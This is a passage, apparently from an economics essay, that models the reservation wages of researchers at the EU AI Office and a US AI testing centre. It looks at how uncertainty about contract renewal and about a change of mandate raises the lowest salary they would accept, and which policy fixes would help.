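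T = 1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵

With an even chance of renewal, T is just under two years. With certain renewal it is six.

Suppose she plans to stay in Washington for three years but sees a 50% chance that the centre's mandate will change after the first year. She would dislike the new mandate enough to value the job at minus 50,000 a year. The table assumes that if she leaves, she can find work in the same city that is as good as her old job at home.

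| Situation | Reservation wage |
|---|---|
| Brussels, renewal certain each year | 192,000 |
| Brussels, 90% chance of renewal each year | 195,000 |
| Brussels, even chance of renewal each year | 217,000 |
| Washington, mandate certain not to change | 204,000 |
| Washington, even chance of a change, and she would leave | 216,000 |
| Washington, even chance of a change, and she would stay | 244,000 |

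If a researcher is free to leave, doubt about the agency's mandate raises the lowest salary she would accept about as much as doubt about her contract does, because either could cut her stay short. Doubt about the mandate raises that salary much more if she would feel obliged to stay, for example because her partner has found a job at the same agency or nobody else could take over her work.

The six-year limit in Brussels matters much less than the early renewals. With three years guaranteed, she would accept 204,000 instead of 217,000, even if she expected no extension. The Commission would lose some flexibility but would not need to change its pay scales.

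The US centre's problem is harder to solve, because no manager can promise what the next director or president will want. Congress could make the mandate more secure by writing the centre's duties into law, including a duty to publish. The AI Office already has this protection, since the Commission can't change the AI Act on its own. But it isn't completely safe from politics. The EU has postponed many of the act's rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, and the Trump administration has attacked EU fines on American technology companies.

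People also differ in how much a new mandate would bother them. An engineer who likes testing models and doesn't mind who sees the results needs no extra pay to accept the risk that the centre will stop publishing them. At a fixed federal salary, the centre will find it easiest to recruit and keep such people, and hardest to keep those who joined because they wanted the public to know what the tests found.
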